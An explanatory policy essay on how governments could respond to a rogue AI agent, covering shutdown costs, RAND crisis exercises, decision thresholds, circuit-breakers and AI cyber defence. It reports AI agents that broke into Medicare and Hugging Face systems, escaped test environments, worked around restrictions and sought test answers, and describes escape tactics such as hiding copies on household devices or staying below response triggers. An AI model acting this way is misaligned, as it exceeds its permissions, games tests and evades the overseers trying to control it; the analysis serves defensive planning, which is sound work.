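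A warning can also be useful without changing public opinion. One reader replied to Elmore that accidents mainly help engineers, who can study the failure and prevent a repeat, as investigators do after plane crashes. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from a security and technology think tank, describes a framework for tracking loss-of-control incidents and reporting them to policymakers. Neither approach needs a frightened public, so neither gives a provoker much to exploit.

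The hardest part of provocation for a rogue agent would be predicting the response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the death toll of COVID-19 at 15 to 35 million and finds that governments have done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. The September 11 attacks killed far fewer people but led to an $8 trillion response. An attack by a rogue agent might lead to no response, a careful search for its machines, or a worldwide shutdown. The search would be the worst outcome for the agent, and it would have no reliable way to provoke a shutdown without risking a search.

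## What would the drastic responses to a rogue AI cost?

A worldwide internet shutdown might cost $43 billion a day and still fail to stop a rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a shutdown and two other last resorts, an electromagnetic pulse and AI built to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when discussing such emergencies.

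He chose options that could reach the whole world and that the United States could attempt alone at short notice. He assumed an extreme emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is likely to cause a catastrophe. In a smaller emergency, cutting the power to one data centre might be enough.

### Three last resorts

Nuclear explosions high above the Earth produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The aim would be to destroy the machines the AI runs on, but the pulse would also damage the power, phone and computer networks that people depend on. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

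The pulse might not even disable the AI. Ordinary building materials weaken it, and Vermeer thinks large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Damage to the grid could still cut off the AI's electricity, but only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment would fail. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover faster than the people trying to stop it.

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. But banks, emergency services, armed forces and power plants also use the internet, so Vermeer expects that a shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being.

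He also doubts that one country could shut down the whole internet, because it has many alternative routes and much of it lies outside any one government's control. A capable AI might find routes that people had missed. Even a complete shutdown would leave existing copies of the AI running, and people would have to find and delete them without using the internet to coordinate.

Defenders could build two kinds of AI to fight a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. The vermin would presumably also slow down the computers for their owners, and either program could escape human control and cause a second emergency.

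Making these programs safer could also make them less effective. The rogue AI might discover the vermin's off switch and use it. Limits that kept hunter/killer AI under control might leave it too weak to beat an opponent without limits. But the hunter/killer AI's owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though he calls the tools highly speculative.

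His test for the pulse is whether it would do more to stop the AI from threatening people than to stop people from responding. He applies this test less explicitly to the other options, but it suits them too. If a rogue AI doubles the number of computers it controls every 10 days, and defenders need 30 days to develop a way to remove it, it will by then control eight times as many computers as it did at the start.

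Now suppose a shutdown halves the AI's speed, so that it doubles every 20 days. The defenders can no longer share files easily, so they need 90 days. The AI ends up with about 23 times as many computers as it started with, and the shutdown has made things worse. If the shutdown had slowed the AI to one doubling every 40 days, it would have ended up with only about five times as many. In this example, a shutdown helps only if it slows the AI by a larger factor than it slows the defenders. The benefit would also have to outweigh the harm to everyone else.

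The test is hardest to pass against the kind of AI Vermeer considers, which can survive without human help and may need the internet less than people do. A weaker AI would suffer more from a shutdown, but defenders could probably stop it more cheaply. Vermeer concludes that governments should try hard to prevent such a crisis and plan with other countries before one begins.

### The cost of a day offline

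Iran's government cut most people off from the global internet from 28 February to 26 May 2026, during a war. Rudaw called it the longest nationwide internet blackout on record. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct damage at $30 million to $40 million a day, or $70 million to $80 million a day including indirect losses.

Factnameh (2026), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, also estimated direct losses at about $40 million a day, assuming that the digital economy, about 4% of Iran's output, stopped completely and everything else carried on. That comes to about $3.5 billion over the whole blackout, or $7 billion at Kolahi's highest figure. But Iran Daily reports that a deputy minister estimated the digital sector's direct losses from outages at only about $14 million a day.

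Estimates for other places vary far more. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against shutdowns, estimates that a day offline would cost Italy about $5 million. GovTech's *How much would it cost worldwide to lose the Internet* (2023) reports the security company Atlas VPN's estimate of $43 billion for the whole world. The table converts the national estimates into shares of a day's output and applies those shares to world output, which is roughly $300 billion a day.

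| Basis of the estimate | Share of a day's output lost | Cost of one day offline worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Society's figure for Italy | 0.08% | $0.2 billion |
| Iran, direct losses only | 4% | $12 billion |
| Iran, highest figure with indirect losses | 8% | $24 billion |
| Atlas VPN's worldwide figure | 14% | $43 billion |

The highest figure is about 200 times the lowest. Atlas VPN used the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks, which describes the results as "rough estimates". The Internet Society uses a statistical model of how shutdowns affect GDP and calls one of its results conservative.

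Past shutdowns can also be a poor guide to the cost of future ones, because countries come to depend more on the internet. Iran Press News (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost of Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. The NetBlocks calculator now gives $125 million for a single day, though some of the increase may come from the different method.

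Most government internet shutdowns are also much narrower than the one Vermeer considers. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* counts 212 shutdowns in 28 countries, with a total cost of $19.7 billion. But almost half of the hours of disruption came from blocks on social media, and many shutdowns affected only one region.

A worldwide shutdown could cost more than these figures suggest. Iran let selected businesses back online during its blackout, and the rest of the world stayed connected. Shutdowns can also spread across borders. According to the Internet Society, Chad lost access when Sudan shut down its internet in 2013, because Chad's connection ran through Sudan. None of the estimates in the table includes the cost of lives lost because people couldn't reach emergency services.

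The cost per day probably changes as a shutdown continues. People can postpone some purchases for a day at little cost, but a business with no income eventually closes. SBS reports that Iran's government said many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline. Multiplying the cost of one day by 90 therefore would not reliably give the cost of three months.

Still, by a rough calculation, a worldwide shutdown at $43 billion a day would cost as much in about six months as the entire $8 trillion American response to September 11. If the shutdown cost the United States 14% of its daily output, the country would lose 5% of a year's output, the limit assumed in the earlier worked example, in about 130 days. At 4%, losing that much would take about 15 months, so the country would stay within the yearly limit.

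Even an expensive internet shutdown may have gaps. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that an Iranian deputy minister said the state would have to cut off electricity instead if the satellite service Starlink spread widely. The Internet Society says there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve aims such as restoring public order or preventing cheating in exams. That is a reason to doubt governments' confidence in shutdowns, though it doesn't show that they would fail against software that spreads through the internet.

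### When security software crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The internet kept working, but according to Neowin the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total.

The failure still cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, according to *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) by Parametrix, a company that models and insures such outages. About a quarter of the 500 had disruptions, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Airlines lost an average of $143 million each, and manufacturers $6 million. The head of Parametrix said worldwide losses could total $15 billion.

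If losing 1% of Windows computers cost $15 billion, simple scaling puts the cost of losing all of them at $1.5 trillion, but the real cost could be lower or higher. Many of the affected computers did essential work for airlines, banks and hospitals, so the average computer would probably cost less to lose. A global shutdown could still cost more than the scaled figure because companies couldn't help each other. An airline whose computers crashed could phone another company for help, but if every company's computers failed at once, nobody would have working ones to lend. Parametrix warned insurers not to rely on the CrowdStrike failure alone when modelling future cloud outages, and the failure seems an even weaker basis for estimating the cost of a global shutdown.

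The CrowdStrike outage may be a better warning about AI tools. CrowdStrike's software was meant to protect computers, but one mistake crashed millions of them at once. Hunter/killer AI could do the same. Companies had at least chosen to install CrowdStrike's software and could ask its engineers how to repair the damage. But if a government released hunter/killer AI in an emergency, companies might not even know what was running on their computers.

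### Twenty-six deaths and no known attacker

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises suggest how officials might consider such measures in a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

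Each run had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. Participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents' goals were unknown.

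What participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

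These responses are incompatible. A government preparing to fight China over Taiwan could hardly ask for China's help locking down networks. If a rogue AI had carried out the attack, blaming China could start a war and give the AI more time to spread.

Waiting for better evidence also has a cost. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that China was responsible and a 40% chance that it was a rogue AI. The right response would limit the damage to $100 billion, while the wrong one would raise it to $1 trillion. If they act against China now, the expected damage is $460 billion (60% of $100 billion plus 40% of $1 trillion). If a week's investigation would identify the attacker but allow another $150 billion of damage, waiting would bring the total to $250 billion ($100 billion plus $150 billion), so they should wait.

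Now suppose officials expect more attacks during that week, which would bring the cost of the delay to $400 billion. Waiting would then lead to $500 billion of damage, so they should act on their best guess, even though it has a 40% chance of being disastrously wrong. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks made participants favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. An attacker might therefore provoke a drastic response without attacking again, as long as officials expected another attack.

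Participants in all four runs also wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might be able to use. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut them down or what the side effects would be. They fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to disconnect.

If officials can't shut down only the dangerous machines, they may have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down far too much. Suppose a country has a million delivery robots that each earn $50 a day, and 10,000 of them have a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Switching off only those 10,000 would cost $500,000 a day in lost earnings, while switching off all million would cost $50 million a day, or 100 times as much.

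In the second turn, participants in every run wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse. In two runs, they disagreed about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

They did find some measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

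Four short exercises can show what officials might find they lack in a crisis, but not how often they would overreact. Participants didn't face the consequences of their decisions, and suggesting a pulse in a discussion is very different from ordering one. Many participants already worked on AI or had an interest in it. The organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs. Of the 17 officials, 11 took part in the fourth run, so the other three runs mostly reflect what analysts thought.

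The exercise also made attribution easier than it might be in reality. After a week, participants simply learned that AI agents were responsible. Real investigators could take much longer or blame the wrong country, and some officials might not believe them even if they were right.

### Reactions to real incidents in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 did much less damage, and the reactions to them were much milder. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during a test run. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names, but that the company had no indication it had reached patients' personal details.

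Information Age reported in November that OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the breach until September. The government then launched an urgent review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach's direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, he also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay.

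Albanese could complain to Altman because the agent belonged to a company that had admitted responsibility. If an agent had escaped its developer's control, there might be nobody to admit responsibility, and investigators would be closer to the position of the participants in the first turn of RAND's exercise.

In October, Anthropic reported that during evaluations and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a very small version of the targeted internet shutdown that participants in RAND's exercises wanted, and it affected only Anthropic's own tests.

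Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reports that the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing.

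The most drastic proposal was a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, but it has not become law. According to Reason magazine, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

Nobody has shown that any of these agents was trying to provoke a reaction. The Medicare agent was doing research, and in most of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The reactions therefore show how people respond to reckless AI agents, and people may respond differently to hostile ones.

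Critics who find the reactions excessive can point to how little damage the agents did. Reason argued that the superintelligence bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Even Anthropic's suspension has a drawback for safety, because a test without live internet access may reveal less about how a model behaves with it.

Others think the reactions are too weak. In The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026), experts call for urgent regulation after the Medicare breach. An agent that broke into a website of aggregate statistics might have broken into one with patients' records, and a more capable agent with the same disregard for limits could do more harm. The Australian government also did not know about the breach for about three months, which is a long time if an agent is still active.

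The small amount of damage doesn't settle whether these reactions are justified, because they are meant to prevent future harm, which could be much greater. Anthropic's suspension looks reasonable because it makes only one company's tests less realistic, and the company can reverse it quickly. An investigation also seems a modest response to companies whose agents have hacked other people's systems, though large fines or lasting restrictions would need a stronger justification.

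A ban on superintelligence is much harder to judge. Suppose it cost the United States 0.5% of its output, or $150 billion a year, and the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would cost $30 trillion, a full year's output. The ban would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by half a percentage point. Someone who puts the chance at 5% a year could think the ban a bargain, provided other countries didn't build the same systems, while someone who puts it at 0.01% would think it a huge waste even if it worked perfectly. The Medicare breach is weak evidence about which of them is right.

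## How can a rich defender refuse the bait without missing a real threat?

A government that faces terrorists usually does best to hold back, partly because a terrorist group seldom grows much while the police take a month to investigate. A rogue AI agent might grow much faster. If it started on 100 computers and doubled that number every week, it would be running on 1,600 after four weeks and more than 400,000 after twelve. Governments that have learned to ignore provocations could therefore ignore a threat they needed to stop early. But if they treat every suspicious program as that threat, anyone who can write one can make them shut down their own networks.

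### When the drastic response is the better choice

Imagine officials have found an agent and don't know whether it will stay small or keep growing. They can clean the computers where they found it, or disconnect much of the country's network for two weeks, which costs $200 billion by itself. The invented totals below include the cost of the response and the damage the agent still does.

| | The threat is small | The threat is growing |
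|---|---|---|
| Limited response | $10 billion | $2,200 billion |
| Drastic response | $210 billion | $400 billion |

Let p be the probability that the threat is growing. The two responses have the same expected cost when

10(1 − p) + 2,200p = 210(1 − p) + 400p,

which gives p = 10%. Above that, officials should disconnect the network, even though a shutdown ordered at 11% will turn out to be unnecessary about nine times in ten.

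More generally, let W be what the drastic response wastes if the threat is small (here $200 billion), and let S be what it saves if the threat is growing (here $1,800 billion). The drastic response is better when

p > W/(W + S).

If the shutdown were aimed at a terrorist group and could prevent at most $50 billion of damage, the threshold would be 80%. Restraint makes sense in that case, but it may be a mistake against an agent that can copy itself.

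The low threshold also makes the defender easy to provoke. Someone who wants the network shut down only has to convince officials there is a 10% chance of a growing agent. The remedies below all try to make officials harder to fool or to reduce the damage from a mistaken shutdown.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three levels of response. At the lowest, defenders watch more closely and isolate particular systems, or at most a single data centre. At the middle level, they shut down cloud regions or parts of the network. At the highest, they cut off power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. A government would move up a level once the incident had done roughly as much damage as the stronger response would do.

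A rule like this helps nervous officials justify holding back. There was no agreed rule for AI loss of control incidents in 2025, when Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025).

A defender that waits for damage before responding may respond too late. If an agent does $100 million of damage in its first week and that weekly figure doubles every week, the total will take almost three months to reach $200 billion. By then the agent could be about a thousand times its original size. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

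A better trigger would depend on what the agent could soon become. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still relies on computers that people can identify, because it hasn't yet built backups elsewhere. Evidence that an agent is in this period could justify a strong response before it has done much harm. But forecasts are easier to dispute than damage, and an agent that knew the rule could try to stay just below the trigger or cross it on purpose.

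Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence before the highest level of response. The threshold can rise that far above 10% if cutting off the power would itself be a catastrophe. If a shutdown wasted $9 trillion when the threat was small and saved $1 trillion when it was growing, officials would need to be 90% sure that it was growing. But if they believe the agent might kill everyone, S, the amount saved, becomes so large that the faintest suspicion seems to justify any shutdown. A provoker could exploit officials who reasoned this way. A rule set in advance could protect them by requiring specific evidence, for example that the agent had copied itself to several cloud providers.

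### Circuit-breakers that reset quickly

Some losses of control would be accidents, as when two companies' AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection for a few minutes may be enough to stop this. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such accidents, which trip automatically at a preset limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic emergency shutdowns.

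A hostile agent would adapt to a brief interruption, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalatory measures against it. Officials would authorise these one step at a time and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Such measures are much harder to prepare politically than circuit-breakers, which companies and governments could install now.

The quick reset makes false alarms cheap. If disconnecting a data centre for 15 minutes costs its customers $100,000, someone who trips the breaker every day costs them $36.5 million a year, which a large company can survive. If officials had to approve each reconnection and took three days to do it, every false alarm would cost $28.8 million.

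So far, the case for circuit-breakers rests on analogies. A falling share price is easy to measure, but nobody has an equally clear way to measure whether an AI system is getting out of control. Gruetzemacher also wants a breaker to disconnect everything if someone tampers with it. That makes sense against an agent that wants to stay online, but an attacker who only wants disruption could cause it by tampering with the breaker.

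Officials may not know at first whether an incident is an accident or an attack. In either case, they could disconnect the affected system and investigate before reconnecting it, as long as the disconnection is narrow enough to tolerate for a few hours.

### Isolating only what the agent uses

Targeted isolation is a third option in the decision table. Suppose it costs $20 billion in total if the threat is small or if the isolation stops a growing agent. If it fails to stop the agent, the government disconnects the network later than it should have, and the total cost reaches $1 trillion.

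If isolation stops a growing agent 70% of the time, its expected cost when the threat is growing is $314 billion, and it beats disconnecting the network whether or not the threat is growing. Even if isolation works only 20% of the time, officials should try it first until they think the chance of a growing threat is above 32%, instead of 10%.

This depends on officials noticing the failure quickly. If they took so long that a failed isolation led to $2.2 trillion of losses, the threshold would fall back to about 12%.

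Isolation also requires defenders to know where the agent is and to control the machines it uses. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated agent may have spread to consumer devices that authorities can't easily target, and expects that an incident too big for one data centre would usually involve many data centres. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercises didn't know which machines they could safely switch off, so an inventory made before a crisis might help with isolation more than any new technology.

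### Measures that expire unless someone renews them

An order to disconnect a network could lapse after three days unless officials produced new evidence for keeping it. Officials usually have an incentive to keep security measures, because whoever removes one takes the blame for the next attack. Automatic expiry would reverse that incentive. Slower measures could lapse after years instead of days. If one scare a year adds $1 billion of yearly spending but each measure lapses after three years, total spending levels off at $3 billion a year.

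An expiry date forces a decision, but lawmakers can still renew a measure out of habit, without weighing its costs and benefits. After September 11, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

A rogue AI agent could wait for the measures to end. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their controls, it reassembles the agent. Defenders who lifted the controls without removing the agent would then face it again.

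This seems a good reason to search for hidden copies, but not to extend a shutdown indefinitely. If another week offline costs $70 billion and the agent's return would cost $2 trillion, the extra week is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a return by at least 3.5 percentage points. A week of fruitless searching may not lower that chance at all if the agent can wait forever. Governments could let the expensive measures lapse first and keep cheaper ones longer. For example, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them.

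### Making attacks less worth answering

If a hospital can work from paper records for a week, the government has less reason to do anything drastic when hackers take down the hospital's computers. In a RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that this kind of resilience could become an advantage in competition between countries. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become routine, and therefore focuses on how much of AI's benefit a country keeps after the losses they cause. In one illustration, a country adopts advanced AI later than its rival but has 5% lower costs from incidents, and eventually overtakes it. The illustration uses invented curves, so it shows only that a small saving can add up.

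Jackson writes about competition, but the argument also applies to provocation. An attacker who relies on induced costs needs a defender who can't carry on as normal.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes resilience against the AI from resilience against the government's own response. They have opposite effects on the decision table:

- If better defences halve the $2,200 billion that a growing agent costs under a limited response, the threshold for disconnecting the network rises from 10% to about 22%. The government can afford to be more patient.
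- If backup systems halve the $200 billion cost of disconnecting the network, the threshold falls to 5%. Each mistake costs half as much, but officials should order a shutdown on weaker evidence.

Gruetzemacher counts this greater willingness to act as a benefit, and it would be one against a real, growing agent. But it also means that more of a provoker's scares would trigger a response. A government worried about provocation should therefore probably start with measures that limit the damage from an attack, though both kinds of resilience save money if officials judge the probabilities well.

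The main objection to resilience is that it costs money in years when nothing happens. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but Gruetzemacher writes that no state has acted on their findings. Backup generators and food reserves are easier to justify because they also help in storms and ordinary power cuts. Gruetzemacher also hopes that resilience would deter a hostile AI by making a takeover harder to plan. That might deter an AI that could safely stay quiet, but not one that already expected people to delete it.

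### Defence by many limited AI services

Resilience would be cheaper if software did more of the work. Drexler's proposal relies on bounded AI services, systems that each do a limited task for people and have no wider goals. One might look for software flaws, another write repairs, and a third test the repairs. Together they could be as capable as a very powerful agent, though no single service would be such an agent.

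Drexler expected such services to reach superhuman ability before anyone built a superhuman agent with its own aims. Defenders could then prepare without opposition. Some services would design attacks and others defences, in simulations that deliberately favoured the attackers. Governments would deploy the defences that won by a wide margin. A hostile agent that appeared later might be a brilliant hacker by today's standards, but it would have no special advantage over opponents who were also brilliant.

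The plan includes continuing surveillance to limit what potentially dangerous people and machines could do, and that surveillance could itself become a very large induced cost. Drexler also accepts that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

Giving an AI system a limited task also doesn't guarantee that it will stay within that task. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, report that the OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 were looking for the test's answers. The agents were running with reduced safeguards and broke into servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Even a system with a narrow task therefore needs restricted permissions, and someone has to check that the restrictions work.

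### What an automatic repair costs

The best evidence that AI services can make defence cheaper comes from a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Seven teams built systems that searched software for flaws and repaired them without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, submitting repairs in an average of 45 minutes. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 repairs for such flaws.

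DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts proving that a flaw exists or assessing a report as a successful task too, so this is not the price of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. That figure leaves out the cost of developing the systems, but it includes failed attempts and seven teams working on the same problems, so a single system might do the job for less.

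By the loss-avoided rule, even $8,300 is worth paying to lower the chance of a $10 million breach by a tenth of a percentage point. The systems also worked outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA paid them $830,000 in prizes for this, or $10,000 a flaw.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

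Attackers can use the same technology, so cheaper repairs help only if defenders gain at least as much from it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. Each team had 15 minutes to protect a machine with security flaws while attacking the other team's identical one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Result | Share of the 46 team entries |
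|---|---|
| Broke into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Did both and kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defenders repaired flaws about twice as often as attackers broke in, a statistically significant difference. But of the 25 teams that repaired something, 14 failed to keep their service fully available, sometimes because they had disrupted it themselves with unrelated changes. On the two stricter measures, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers'.

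*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) calls this result an equilibrium, but 23 matches are too few to show that the two sides are equal. The defenders also had the password to their own machine, while the attackers had only an address. One of the organisations behind the experiment, Alias Robotics, makes the software it tested. *Certifying Ghosts* also cites later tests in which defending agents cut attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. In those tests, a small model that a company could run on its own computers defended as well as a leading one, which matters for firms with little money.

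Heldt and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, on flaws whose solutions were not public. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two of the five software environments and lower in the other three. The two scores measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a general advantage for either side. In 92 of the 524 tests where a repair blocked the original attack, another attack still worked.

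### Repairs that nobody has installed

A repair written in 45 minutes protects nobody until users install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 13,000 organisations, the median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. The organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that an American government list identified as known to be in use by attackers, down from 38%. Most of this delay does not come from writing the repair. If writing takes two weeks and installing takes 43 days, cutting the writing to 45 minutes shortens the whole process by only a quarter.

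AI has made the queue longer. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software. The company had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 629. At $8,300 each, repairing them all would cost about $315 million, a trivial sum for a rich country. But there are too few people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

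The backlog may be less dangerous than it looks. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for a security company, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. So defenders can't yet rely on AI to tell them which flaws to fix first, and the same weakness makes AI a poor filter for alarms. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 repairs at the time, while Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202.

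Repairs went faster where a company controlled its own software. Anthropic reports that businesses used one of its tools to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower to use such tools. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission to accept it.
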